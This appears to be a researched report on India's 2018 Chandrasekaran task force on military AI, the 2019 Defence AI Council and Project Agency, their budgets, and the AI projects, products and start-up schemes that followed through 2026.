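# India's 2018 Chandrasekaran Task Force on AI for National Security and Defence

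## The task force: its members, mandate and recommendations

In February 2018 India's Ministry of Defence set up a task force to advise it on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The ministry called it the Task Force on Strategic Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for National Security and Defence. Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, who also chairs Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest conglomerates. The task force delivered its report to the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 June 2018. In February 2019, on the task force's advice, the ministry created the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency to direct and carry out its work on AI.

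The ministry does not appear to have published the report. Outsiders know its contents through a press statement from the day it was delivered, the February 2019 order that put the recommendations into effect, and a list of seven "major recommendations" in the 2022 answer. The press statement is the least informative of the three, although it has shaped much of the news coverage.

### India's defence establishment

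The Ministry of Defence oversees the army, navy and air force and much of the industry that supplies them. Its Department of Defence Production is responsible for arms manufacture and for the state-owned defence companies, including Bharat Electronics, which makes radars and other military electronics, and the aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics. The ministry's research arm, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), runs its own laboratories. The Integrated Defence Staff is a joint headquarters for the three services. India states its budgets in crore, or tens of millions, so ₹100 crore is one billion rupees, about $12 million at 2023 exchange rates.

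The Department of Defence Production took the lead on AI. It issued the order that created the task force, and its secretary, Ajay Kumar, spoke publicly for the project. The Ministry of Defence already had some AI research to build on. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the ministry's written reply to the lower house of parliament on 21 March, the junior minister Subhash Bhamre listed four research projects. One was a system to manage and summarise intelligence reports, and another was a set of cooperating robots. The other two concerned "net-centric" operations, in which forces share information over a common network.

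### Five months of work

The task force's founding order is dated 2 February 2018, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), the order that followed the report. The task force had met twice by 21 May 2018, on 10 February and 28 April, according to a ministry press release of that day, available in 5 Dariya News' *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018).

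Later official accounts are less accurate. In a reply to parliament on 28 March 2022, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, the ministry said the task force was founded in March 2018. But the task force had already met on 10 February, and Bhamre had given February as the founding month in an earlier reply, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Indian forces getting ready for AI*. According to the website of Rajnath Singh, Sitharaman's successor as defence minister, Kumar told an audience in 2022 that the task force had submitted its recommendations within three months. It took just under five. Three months would fit a start in March, so the two errors may have a common origin.

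At the April meeting the members discussed how AI would work in practice. Their approach starts with a particular use and the data it generates. Machine-learning software, which finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, uses those data to build a profile of normal behaviour and flags departures from it for further analysis. The ministry's release presents this method, which engineers call anomaly detection, as essentially the basis for AI applications in general. It suits border surveillance, network security and spotting engine faults early, but has much less to do with the unmanned tanks and "automatic robotic rifles" that Kumar described to a news agency three weeks later (NDTV, *India Working On Unmanned Tanks, Vessels, Robotic Weaponry For Future Wars*, 2018).

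The approach is useless without a definite use in mind, so the members decided to hold a workshop to list such uses. Sitharaman opened it in New Delhi on 21 May. According to Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge*, she asked the task force to establish where the forces stood on AI, how they could connect with private companies, and what would "encourage yet regulate" their use of it. She named the lack of infrastructure as a challenge. The head of DRDO, S. Christopher, argued for AI on the grounds that people could no longer work through all the data coming in. Kumar noted that China had set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and that machines do not get tired or bored. He also wanted industry and the forces to work as partners rather than as buyer and seller.

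According to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018), the task force consulted officers of the three services and the Coast Guard, and representatives of nine state-owned defence companies, four of them shipyards. It also consulted the Ordnance Factory Board, which then ran the government's weapons and ammunition factories.

### The members

The ministry described the task force as "multi-stakeholder", with members from government, the services, universities, industry and start-ups. According to the defence magazine FORCE, which quoted from the founding order, the army, navy, air force, Indian Space Research Organisation, Atomic Energy Commission and defence ministry all had representatives. The other members were the chairman and managing director of Bharat Electronics and people from universities and think tanks. GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran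 Task force constituted to study AI application in military* identifies the academic institutions as the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai. VentureBeat's *India wants to use AI in weapons systems* also lists the finance ministry.

Only Chandrasekaran, Gulshan Rai and R. Shashank Reddy can be named as members with confidence. FORCE and GKToday both name Rai, who was then National Cyber Security Coordinator. Reddy, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, mentioned his membership in two 2018 articles. These articles are the closest thing to a member's own account of the subject, but he wrote them in his own name and did not disclose the task force's discussions.

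FORCE counted 18 members, including Chandrasekaran, while GKToday describes a 17-member task force headed by him. Eighteen is the better figure because FORCE drew on the order and its list of names. GKToday probably didn't count the chairman.

### The mandate and the ministry's summary

The ministry gave the task force eight goals. Four directly concerned military strength: a "tactical deterrent in the region", future weapons that might transform warfare, intelligent and autonomous robots, and stronger cyber defence. The ministry also wanted to keep non-state actors in check and to get better at collecting, analysing and creating data. The remaining two goals were to support peaceful and commercial uses of AI and to mitigate catastrophic risk. In its release, the ministry did not rank the goals or explain how they fit together.

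The terms of reference also number eight and are more specific. The table lists them beside the ministry's statement of 30 June 2018, as NDTV reported it the day after the task force delivered its report.

| Term of reference (May 2018 release) | Ministry's statement on the finished report |
|---|---|
| Study the use of AI by leading countries, including the US, China, Japan, Germany and Russia | No mention |
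| Study the level of AI and machine learning in India, particularly for defence | The report studied this level; no finding given |
| Recommend how to make India "a significant power of AI in defence" in aviation, naval and land systems and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare, covering defensive, offensive and counter-AI needs and arrangements for AI safety | The report suggested making India such a power in the same six areas; no measures given |
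| Recommend policies and institutions to regulate and encourage military AI, with more attention to AI in DRDO, Bharat Electronics, service units and selected universities | The report made such recommendations; none given |
| Recommend ways to work with start-ups and commercial industry | The report made such recommendations; none given |
| Recommend requests for information to issue over the next two years, on AI with both civilian and military uses | No mention |
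| Recommend strategies for working with American start-ups | No mention |
| Recommend the funding required | No mention |

For the terms of reference it covers, the statement mostly repeats the ministry's original instructions in the past tense. FII News' *Defence sector to use AI/ML* (2018) lists, as the first item under "The Task Force has recommended", that it "studied" the level of AI development in India. The wording changes "study" to "studied" and "make recommendations" to "made recommendations", but adds nothing that the task force found or proposed.

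Bhamre later told the lower house that the government was studying the report, and NDTV described it as recommending the use of AI in aviation, naval, land, cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. That list came from the ministry before the task force had finished its work. It is good evidence of what officials wanted advice on, but no evidence that the members concluded, for instance, that India should apply AI to nuclear or biological warfare, or of what they might have meant by that. Sitharaman's emphasis had also differed slightly from the list. At the workshop she placed cyber, nuclear and space high on the agenda, but space is not among the six areas, although the space agency had a representative on the task force.

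### The seven recommendations

Almost four years later, on 28 March 2022, the government gave its first substantive public list of the recommendations. Ajay Bhatt, a junior defence minister, included it in a written reply to Sanjay Raut, a member of the upper house. Each item is about a line long.

The task force's first recommendation was that the ministry build its AI strategy into its defence strategy. AI would then be part of ordinary military planning rather than a separate technology programme. The task force also recommended two bodies, a high-level council to set direction and a project agency to do the work.

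Two recommendations covered the data and facilities needed to build AI systems. The ministry was to develop a framework for managing data, set up a data management office and appoint a data management officer. This follows from the approach the members had discussed in April, because software can learn what normal activity looks like on a border or a network only if somebody has collected the records, put them in a usable form and decided who may see them. The ministry was also to expand its existing data centres and establish a central network of test beds, where developers can try out a system before a service adopts it. This fairly directly addresses Sitharaman's complaint about infrastructure.

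The task force proposed a framework for working with companies, encouraging start-ups to develop military AI and managing intellectual property. Intellectual property is a practical obstacle because, if a start-up trains a system on the army's data, both sides need to know who owns the result and whether the company may sell it elsewhere. Bhatt's reply gives no terms. In *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, published the day after the report was delivered, Reddy (2018) argued that India's existing ways of buying weapons were too inflexible for AI and that the country needed new ones. He thought India lagged well behind the United States and China in research and had no company like Google or Alibaba to pay for it. He saw India's strengths as its start-ups and its large pool of talent at home and abroad. If he was right, the framework for industry would be among the most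 important of the seven items, since the state could not expect to develop the technology by itself.

Under the last two items, all defence training centres and institutes were to run AI courses for military personnel, and the ministry was to set aside ₹1,000 crore of the defence budget for AI each year for five years.

The list covers the terms of reference unevenly. It has a good deal on institutions, industry and funding, but nothing on what other countries were doing, American start-ups or countering an enemy's AI. No item mentions a weapon, a mission or any of the six areas of warfare, and none deals with the arrangements for AI safety that the ministry had asked for.

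There are at least two possible explanations for this. The task force may have concluded that India's difficulty was organisation, and that choosing weapons could wait until the forces had data, trained people and a budget. Or the report may have discussed weapons and threats at length, and the ministry withheld that material from parliament. Bhatt called the seven items the "major" recommendations, which implies that there were others. Officials wrote the 2019 order within eight months of receiving the report, and it too is about strategy, training, funding and the two bodies. This supports the first explanation only weakly, because a public order would probably leave out secret material anyway.

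The government did not keep all its AI reports secret in 2018. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2018) hosts on its website the full report of an AI task force that the commerce ministry set up in 2017. No full copy of the defence report seems to have surfaced. Some secrecy is easy to defend for a document that covers offensive needs, but the ministry could have separately released the parts on training courses and data offices, for which secrecy is harder to defend.

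### Two civilian plans

The commerce ministry's task force was older but had the same political sponsor. Sitharaman set it up on 24 August 2017 as commerce minister and moved to the defence ministry within weeks. It also had 18 members, and its chairman was V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Its subject was India's economic transformation. *Indian task force wants to ease AI into its society* (Sharma, 2017) quotes one member, G. S. Madhusudan, dismissing the idea of AI as a weapon and a way to get ahead of other countries as "really childish". Less than five months later, Sitharaman's new ministry was asking for a regional deterrent.

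The Kamakoti task force submitted its report on 19 January 2018, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018), and the government released it in March. The report covered ten fields, including manufacturing, farming, technology for disabled people and national security. Its main proposal was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission to coordinate the work of all ministries, with ₹1,200 crore over five years. Analytics India Magazine's *AI Task Force Head V Kamakoti Explains Recommendations, Road Map* lists annual allocations of ₹50 crore for core activities, ₹25 crore for each centre of excellence, and ₹20 crore for a test bed and a data centre. The defence task force later asked for nearly as much each year as the Kamakoti task force had proposed for all five years.

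The report's treatment of defence drew criticism at once. Reddy (2018), in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision*, welcomed the report overall and praised its frankness about India's lack of good data and its willingness to discuss ethics, but found its handling of national security "perfunctory". He argued that military AI would depend on close relations between the armed forces and private companies, and wanted the group's views on how to build them. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, objected that the report covered the cost and capacity problems of using AI in national security but did not address the legal ones. Since the state may limit privacy and free expression on grounds of national security, the centre wanted clear accountability, oversight and human rights impact assessments.

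Reddy supposed that the Kamakoti group had gone lightly over security because the defence ministry had a task force of its own. This is possible, but the group submitted its report two weeks before the ministry's order creating the task force, so its members would have had to know about it in advance or revise the text afterwards. Two members who might have known were Ajay Kumar, then an official of the electronics and IT ministry, and Aloke Mukherjee of DRDO. There was also time for revision, since Kamakoti described the January version as draft findings, which the government approved in March. Kamakoti's interview with Analytics India Magazine suggests a simpler reason. He called the report an umbrella document, whose directives each ministry was to apply to its own field, which would have left the detail on defence to the defence ministry.

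The other civilian plan came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister had asked it to establish a national AI programme. On 8 February 2018, six days after the defence ministry's order, a committee of the government's most senior civil servants asked it to write a national strategy. NITI Aayog put its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on its website on 4 June as a discussion paper. The paper concentrates on five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. NITI Aayog chose them for their benefit to society, under the slogan "AI for All", and did not include defence. Reddy had warned in March that the think tank might duplicate the Kamakoti group's work. There was little to duplicate on defence, because of the three plans the government had by the end of June 2018, only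 the task force's unpublished report dealt with the armed forces at any length.

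## The 2019 order: the Defence AI Council, the Project Agency and their money

The Department of Defence Production issued its four-page order on 8 February 2019. The Ministry of Defence defined the order's scope as the three services, the Coast Guard, the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO, the quality inspectorates, the ordnance factories and the state-owned defence companies. All of them were to build AI into their strategies "in an appropriate manner", and each was left to decide what that meant.

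The order is more specific about training. Defence training centres had to work out what courses they needed and offer them. The service headquarters were to sponsor suitable people for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates, and the ministry wanted personnel to take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies. The order is weaker on data than the task force's advice and doesn't mention the data management office or its officer. The council was to give guidance on sharing data, and the agency could spend some of its money on preparing data.

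### The council

The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council. The other official members are the chiefs of the army, navy and air force, the Defence Secretary, the Secretary for Defence Production, the head of DRDO, the financial adviser for the defence services, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Chief of the Integrated Defence Staff. The order also allows for "eminent representatives" of industry and universities, but does not name them or specify how many. The Secretary for Defence Production is also the member secretary, who normally prepares a committee's agenda and follows up on its decisions.

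The council has seven duties. It is to make AI part of defence strategy, give strategic direction, and advise on data sharing and on partnerships with industry. It is also to review the ethical and safe use of AI, and recommendations about acquiring "technology and startups". Its last duty is to set policies with other government institutions and companies to deter the misuse of technology.

The council's job is mostly to guide and review. It can adjust the funding, but the order gives it no power to approve a project or buy a system. Its strength is its membership. If the air force refused to share maintenance records with a developer, for instance, the minister, the air chief and the financial adviser could settle the matter in one meeting. But all ten officials have other full-time jobs, and the order requires them to meet only twice a year, with extra meetings as needed.

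The list of members predates the post of Chief of Defence Staff, which the government created at the end of 2019. The chief is the country's most senior military officer, and his job includes getting the three services to plan and buy together. The ministry does not appear to have published an amendment adding the post to the council. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023), by D. S. Hooda, a retired lieutenant general at the Delhi Policy Group, a think tank, describes the membership without mentioning a Chief of Defence Staff. This is only weak evidence that the post was not added, because the paper cites the 2019 order and leaves out some of the original members too. The new chief may well attend, and the Chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, who works under him, has a seat.

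### The agency

The Defence AI Project Agency looks on paper like another committee, despite its name. The Secretary for Defence Production heads it ex officio, and an additional secretary from the same department is its member secretary. It includes three representatives of the service headquarters and others from the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO, the state-owned companies, private industry and universities. The order does not provide for a full-time director or permanent staff. The financial adviser and the cyber security coordinator sit on the council but not on the agency, and the Coast Guard has no named seat on either body.

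The agency is responsible for carrying out the whole order, and it has ten duties of its own. The first is to choose a preferred "technology stack", meaning a common set of hardware and software for storing data, training AI systems and running them. The navy could then use a tool built for the army without rebuilding it. The agency also sets standards and adapts standard procedures for developing and delivering AI projects.

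The agency's duties include reviewing how the ministry's organisations classify and rank their "use cases", the particular jobs they want AI to do. These can be single components, sub-systems or complete systems. A developer receives the next instalment of funding only after reaching an agreed milestone. The agency then checks that the project is on time and on budget, that the users have a plan to adopt it, and that both users and developers have enough skilled people. It is also supposed to encourage the use of AI in existing equipment where the benefits are clear.

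The two remaining duties are to write a policy on intellectual property and another on selecting "strategic industry partners" and contracting with them.

Suppose the army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video. The agency would review the request's priority, and the developer would build the software on the common stack. The agency might pay one instalment for a prototype and another after a field trial, while checking that army units had the people to operate it. This assumes that somebody has already ranked the army's request against the navy's and the air force's. The agency "reviews" that ranking, but the order does not specify who makes it.

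### One secretary in two posts

The Secretary for Defence Production runs the council's business and also heads the agency the council is meant to guide. This is practical because the council's decisions go straight to the official who has to carry them out. However, the council also depends heavily on the same official for its view of how the agency is doing. The service chiefs could object to what they hear, but the order provides for no independent report or audit.

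The agency's place in the production department raises a second difficulty. The department's secretary oversees the state-owned defence companies, which are one group of suppliers, and also leads the agency, which writes the rules for choosing suppliers. Representatives of those companies sit on the agency too. A start-up competing with Bharat Electronics might reasonably doubt that the rules would be neutral, and the agency's private-sector members could have conflicts of interest of their own. The order has no provision for either case.

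Choosing the department still made sense because it had organised the task force and could direct companies that knew how to turn a prototype into military equipment. But the department is distant from the people who use the equipment. Although the services have seats on the agency, the agency cannot order a commander to adopt a system. With producers in charge, it could easily finish many products that no unit had asked for, which is presumably why the order requires it to review adoption plans with "user groups".

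### ₹400 crore a year

The order provided 40% of the money that the task force had asked for, from two different sources.

| | ₹ crore a year | ₹ crore over five years | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's request | 1,000 | 5,000 | The defence budget |
| Project Agency | 100 | 500 | An allocation by the ministry |
| Army, navy and air force | 300 | 1,500 | ₹100 crore earmarked by each from its existing budget |
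| Total under the order | 400 | 2,000 | |

The earmark did not enlarge the services' budgets, so each service had to find its ₹100 crore by giving up something else or counting work it had already planned. The order restricts the money to "AI specific application development" but does not define the phrase, so a service could easily have relabelled existing work. It is also unclear whether a service needed the agency's consent to spend its share.

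The agency itself controlled only a quarter of the total, or 10% of what the task force had wanted. This money had to cover projects, computing infrastructure, data preparation and training across the whole ministry. Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019) reported that, shortly before the order, the government had approved ₹73.9 crore for DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics to develop AI for signals intelligence, the analysis of intercepted transmissions. That project alone would have used nearly three-quarters of the agency's annual budget.

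All these sums are tiny compared with the defence budget. India spent ₹452,996 crore on defence in 2019–20, according to the parliamentary report *Demands for Grants (2025-26)* (Standing Committee on Defence, 2025), so ₹400 crore was about 0.09% of the total and the full request would have been 0.22%. By 2023–24 defence spending had risen to ₹609,504 crore, and ₹400 crore was less than 0.07% of it.

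More money would not necessarily have produced more AI. In February 2025 the Defence Secretary told the committee that the ministry's problem with equipment budgets was "absorptive capacity", its ability to sign contracts and take delivery in time. Field trials alone sometimes lasted two or three years. In 2023–24 the army spent ₹28,614 crore of its original capital allocation of ₹37,342 crore, a shortfall 87 times its AI earmark. The secretary was talking about defence equipment in general, and late deliveries of missile systems from Russia were part of the explanation. But slow contracts and long trials would hurt AI projects more than most, since the software can be out of date before a trial ends.

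### What became of the money

The ministry does not appear to have published what the agency received or spent, or whether each service set aside its ₹100 crore. The capital spending tables it supplies to parliament list totals for each service and for research. A service's AI earmark would not be visible in a total of tens of thousands of crore.

The latest official figure seems to be from August 2022. In a written reply to the upper house, reproduced in the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), the junior minister Ajay Bhatt said that the Department of Defence Production "has earmarked Rs 100 crore per year for AI projects for Armed Forces". This is probably the same money as the agency's allocation, since the amounts match. Bhatt did not mention the services' ₹300 crore, and earmarking money does not prove that it was spent.

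Counted from 2019–20, the first full financial year after the order, the five years ended in March 2024. The often-quoted figure of about $12 million a year for India's military AI budget is the agency's ₹100 crore from this scheme. No recent official source seems to support it as a current figure.

The ministry does not appear to have announced a successor either. The Department of Defence Production's chapter in the ministry's annual report for 2024–25, the first year after the scheme, describes the council and the agency but gives no budget for either. It says the state-owned companies were to earmark "appropriate funds" for their own AI products, so the companies would bear at least part of the cost.

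Money for military AI can also come through DRDO. The defence minister has approved an extra ₹500 crore for "deep-tech" and other advanced projects under DRDO's Technology Development Fund, according to The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds*, and the limit for one project has gone up from ₹10 crore to ₹50 crore. The category could include AI, but the ₹500 crore is not set aside for it, and the fund is controlled by DRDO rather than the Project Agency.

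The government's largest AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began just as the defence scheme was running out. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). This is about five times the total promised in the 2019 order. None of the mission's seven parts is specifically military, though the armed forces may benefit from its computing centres or from the start-ups it finances.

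The defence budget was large enough to allow a replacement. The total for 2026–27 is ₹784,678 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Defence. If the ministry had kept AI at the share of spending that the order implied in 2019–20, it would now be setting aside nearly ₹700 crore a year.

### Meetings and decisions

The council is supposed to meet twice a year, so it should have met about 15 times by the end of 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published the date, agenda or minutes of any meeting. The agency also does not seem to have published any decisions in its own name, such as a technology stack, a ranked list of use cases, or a policy on intellectual property or industry partners. Secrecy could explain the missing list of use cases, but it is a poor explanation for the missing policies, because companies would need to read them before deciding whether to work with the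 ministry.

Official accounts of the two bodies have hardly changed since 2019. The passage on AI in the Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report 2023-24* repeats the order's language about the council providing "necessary guidance" on policy and structural support. The production department used the same sentence a year later. Both passages describe what the government set the bodies up to do, but neither mentions a meeting or a decision, and nor does Bhatt's reply of August 2022.

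The nearest thing to a common standard is the "AI Maturity Model" in the 2024–25 chapter, a method for organisations to judge their own AI capabilities. The order assigned this kind of work to the agency, but the department did not credit the agency with the model. DRDO had a framework and guidelines for its own AI projects by August 2022. These may follow standards that the agency had agreed, or DRDO may have gone ahead alone, which is the sort of duplication a central agency could have prevented.

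Both bodies may have worked regularly in private. The department has been active and reports more AI products from the state-owned companies each year, but those products are poor evidence of the agency's own work. The government told parliament that it had assigned the companies an AI roadmap by early January 2019, a month before the agency existed, and the department could have supervised the roadmap through its ordinary control of the companies.

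### Hooda's assessment

In February 2023, the scheme's fourth year, Hooda called the two bodies and their funding "reasonable steps" by the ministry but warned that adoption would be "patchy and suboptimal" unless the forces prepared themselves. The services kept their data in separate stores, some of it not machine-readable, and their networks were not fully connected. Officers changed posts too quickly to build expertise. He also considered ordinary military procurement too slow for AI.

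Hooda put Indian military spending on AI at ₹400 crore a year, or about $50 million, and called it "clearly inadequate" beside China's, which he said was more than 30 times as much. His Chinese figure goes back to a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which estimated that the Chinese military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI research and procurement. That is 32 to 54 times India's $50 million, so "more than 30" is at the low end of the range.

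The two figures are not directly comparable. The Chinese figure is an outside estimate that covers both research and purchases. The Indian figure is the amount provided for in one order, which may be more than the agency and the services spent. It also leaves out AI work that DRDO and the state-owned companies paid for themselves, such as the ₹73.9 crore signals-intelligence project. If DRDO had spent all of that sum in a single year, the ratio would still have been between 27 and 46.

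A large amount of uncounted work would narrow the gap more. For China to be spending only ten times as much, even on the lower Chinese estimate, India would have needed about ₹880 crore more in military AI spending a year, roughly 8% of DRDO's capital spending in 2022–23. That is possible, but there is no published total to check it against. Hooda was almost certainly right that China spends far more, but the multiple of 30 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Even if India had spent the task force's full ₹1,000 crore, China would still have spent about 13 to 22 times as much.

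His main proposal was that the Chief of Defence Staff should oversee an AI strategy and the Integrated Defence Staff should house a new Directorate of Artificial Intelligence. Its policy section would assess technologies with the service headquarters and stop the services from duplicating each other's programmes. A data section would bring the services' data into central stores and work on joining up their networks. The services would still do most of the buying, but an acquisition section would approve expensive programmes and write a separate procurement policy for AI.

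Much of this overlaps with the agency's duties under the 2019 order. Hooda did not say that the agency had failed, but four years after its creation he described its work as something it "will" do. There would have been less need for a second office if the agency had already been setting priorities across the services and writing usable procurement rules. The important difference is that a directorate at the joint headquarters would answer to the forces that use the systems, while the agency answers to the department that oversees production. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the joint staff spent only ₹904 crore of the ₹1,839 crore originally allocated to it for capital items in 2023–24.

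The joint headquarters has since taken on at least some of this role. In October 2026 it signed a five-year agreement with the Indian start-up Sarvam to develop and deploy AI for all three services, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). The work includes research, training, knowledge management and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The 2019 order made the agency responsible for the policy on choosing and contracting with such partners, but the Integrated Defence Staff signed this agreement.

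## What was built: company roadmaps, service projects and start-ups

The military AI figures that the government publishes most regularly are about the state-owned defence companies. The Department of Defence Production had assigned these companies a roadmap by early January 2019, and the Ministry of Defence also asked the ordnance factories to develop AI products, according to Industrial Automation India's *Defence Ministry to prepare forces for use of Artificial Intelligence*. By March 2022 each company had its own roadmap. The companies were to create AI products "relevant to their platforms", according to the ministry's *Annual Report 2024-25*, meaning the ships, aircraft, vehicles and electronics they already made.

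### What counted as a project

The ministry does not appear to have published the roadmaps, and its accounts of them do not identify who chose the projects. The companies probably proposed many of the known projects, because these are so close to their ordinary business, though the department had enough authority over the companies to impose targets.

The companies also had to set aside their own money, which gave them a reason to pick things they could sell or use themselves. They could afford it, since they produced goods worth ₹93,985 crore in 2023–24, including the output of seven companies that the government formed from the ordnance factories in 2021. The Project Agency's entire ₹100 crore a year would have been about 0.1% of that.

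The projects varied widely. The Defence Space's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Indian Defence Sector*, a series of articles, describes one to design new alloys. Machine learning can predict which mixtures of metals are likely to be strong and to expand little when heated, so engineers have fewer candidates to make and test. The developers began with H13, a tool steel. Another project uses data from mining machines to predict when they will need maintenance. Two state-owned defence companies work in these fields: Mishra Dhatu Nigam makes special alloys and BEML makes mining machines. A third, Yantra India, makes ammunition parts and railway axles. Its AI roadmap has six "smart manufacturing" initiatives, according to the May 2026 magazine of SCOPE (2026), an association of state-owned companies.

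Work like this can help the forces indirectly, through better shells or cheaper steel. But in its totals, the ministry would count a study of tool steel the same as a system for finding enemy vehicles.

### The official counts

The junior minister Ajay Bhatt gave parliament two counts in 2022, and the department published a later one in its 2024–25 annual report.

| Date | Projects | Finished | Unfinished | Share finished | Source |
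|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2022 | 61 | 26 | 35 | 43% | Indian Defence Industries |
| 1 August 2022 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 57% | Press Information Bureau |
| 31 March 2025 | 146 | 77 | 69 | 53% | Ministry of Defence |

The companies finished 14 projects in the four months between Bhatt's two replies, but only 37 in the next 32 months. They may well have hurried to finish products for the ministry's large AI exhibition in July 2022. The number of unfinished projects has more than doubled since then, which is not necessarily a sign of trouble, because a company that keeps starting projects will always have some unfinished. The figures also may not be quite comparable, because Bhatt counted projects "identified for development" in 2022, while the 2025 figure covers projects that the companies had "undertaken".

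Mohd Asif, a research intern at the Indian think tank IMPRI, reports 106 projects and 40 finished products. This may be an official count made sometime between August 2022 and March 2025, but the annual report's figures have replaced it.

Asif also describes the 40 products as "integrated into various defence applications". The ministry did not claim this. Bhatt said the companies had "completed" projects, and the annual report describes products as "developed". Both words describe the developer's work. Before an army unit can use a new surveillance system, the army normally has to test it, fund it, sign a contract, take delivery and train the operators, and the project can fail at any of these steps. None of the three counts shows how many products the forces bought or put into service.

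Completion is probably a better sign of use for factory tools than for military products, because a shipyard that builds software for its own welders can start using it at once. The figures may therefore give a fair idea of how much the companies use AI in their own plants, but they are a poor guide to its use by the forces.

### The 75 products of July 2022

On 11 July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at the ministry's first "AI in Defence" exhibition in New Delhi. The organisers probably chose the number to match the 75th anniversary of Indian independence, which the event was helping to celebrate. The services, DRDO, the state-owned companies, start-ups and private industry had developed the products over the previous four years, according to Rajnath Singh's website. The products covered logistics, cyber security, simulators, robots and a category called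 "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems". Ajay Kumar, by then Defence Secretary, said that more than 100 further projects were under way.

The companies had finished only 40 projects by 1 August, so at least 35 of the 75 products on show must have come from other developers.

The ministry singled out three company products for their civilian uses and "good market potential":

- Bharat Electronics had developed software that transcribes and analyses speech.
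- BEML had a system that monitors drivers for fatigue.
- Garden Reach Shipbuilders & Engineers, a shipyard in Kolkata, had software that looks for defects in X-rays of welds.

The ministry hoped that the three AI products would bring the companies new business. Its announcement does not mention any orders from the services or any unit already using the products. The 2024–25 annual report lists the main achievements of all three companies, including 100 air-defence control centres from Bharat Electronics, a tank engine from BEML and several ships from Garden Reach, but none of the AI products. This is only weak evidence about sales, since a small software contract would be unlikely to appear in such a list.

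The weld software may not need a military buyer. The Defence Space recommends a similar product for shipbuilding and any other steel fabrication. That product uses digital films, which need no darkroom or chemicals, and AI to read them faster. Garden Reach was building 42 vessels in 2024–25, so it had many welds of its own to inspect.

### Data, training and start-ups

The services acted on some of the task force's advice. In March 2022 Bhatt told parliament that they had written data policies and appointed data management officers. They had also set up an AI sub-committee and a joint working group on AI across the three services, and each service had identified the main areas where it wanted AI projects.

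The task force had asked for a data framework, a data office and a data officer for the whole ministry. Officers in each service can organise their own records, but they cannot decide what the army will share with the air force. The working group could have dealt with this, although Bhatt did not describe its powers or decisions. When Hooda wrote a year later, the services still kept their data in separate stores.

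The services were sending officers of various ranks to their own AI courses and to courses at universities. The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, a university under the ministry, had trained more than 1,000 "professionals" in AI and machine learning by August 2022, according to the Press Information Bureau. The figure does not show how many were serving officers. This is a real start, but the task force wanted AI courses at every defence training centre.

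The air force had also created a unit called UDAAN to develop software, including an application for planning and analysing air campaigns. All the DRDO laboratories that design complete systems had formed AI groups to put AI features into every product.

The main channel for start-ups is Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), through which the ministry sets military problems as "challenges" for companies to solve. By July 2022 the AI challenges included managing radio frequencies, detecting underwater activity, analysing satellite images and telling friendly forces from hostile ones. The ministry launched iDEX in April 2018, two months before the task force reported, though it often mentions the scheme in its accounts of the task force's results. At most, the task force encouraged the ministry to use an existing scheme for AI.

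By March 2025 the ministry's main quality-assurance directorate was working on 78 iDEX projects. This suggests that a good number had passed the idea stage, though the total covers all technologies and the ministry gives no separate figure for AI.

The task force also asked for a way to manage intellectual property. The ministry had already started a programme in April 2018 to help the state-owned companies protect their inventions. Those companies have since filed 6,187 applications for patents and other rights, of which 2,901 have succeeded. But registering these inventions does not settle who owns software that a start-up trains on army data.

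### AI in Operation Sindoor

In May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. Defence officials later said the military had used AI to combine data from sensors, weapons and other sources to identify enemy positions. They also said an AI weather system, drawing on 26 years of data, had helped with long-range precision targeting, according to Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026). Wind and air density push shells and rockets off course, so a better forecast can bring them closer to their targets.

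This is the military's own account, and the military had good reasons to present its technology as a success. The account is plausible, because combining data from many sensors is a common military use of AI and forecasting from long weather records is well established. But as Business Today reported it, the account includes no error rates and no comparison with what analysts could have done without the software. It also does not identify the developers, who may have been from the army itself, DRDO, a state-owned company or a private firm, so the operation does not show that the company roadmaps succeeded.

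If the account is broadly right, the forces had moved beyond exhibitions and prototypes by 2025, which would be better evidence of progress than the 77 finished products.

### Project Ekam

The army has also built AI tools for office work. Its Ekam platform drafts, translates and summarises documents and has a chat function, according to Indian Masterminds' coverage of the army's display at the 2026 India AI summit. The platform is "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks, so a staff officer can summarise a secret document without sending it to a commercial company's servers.

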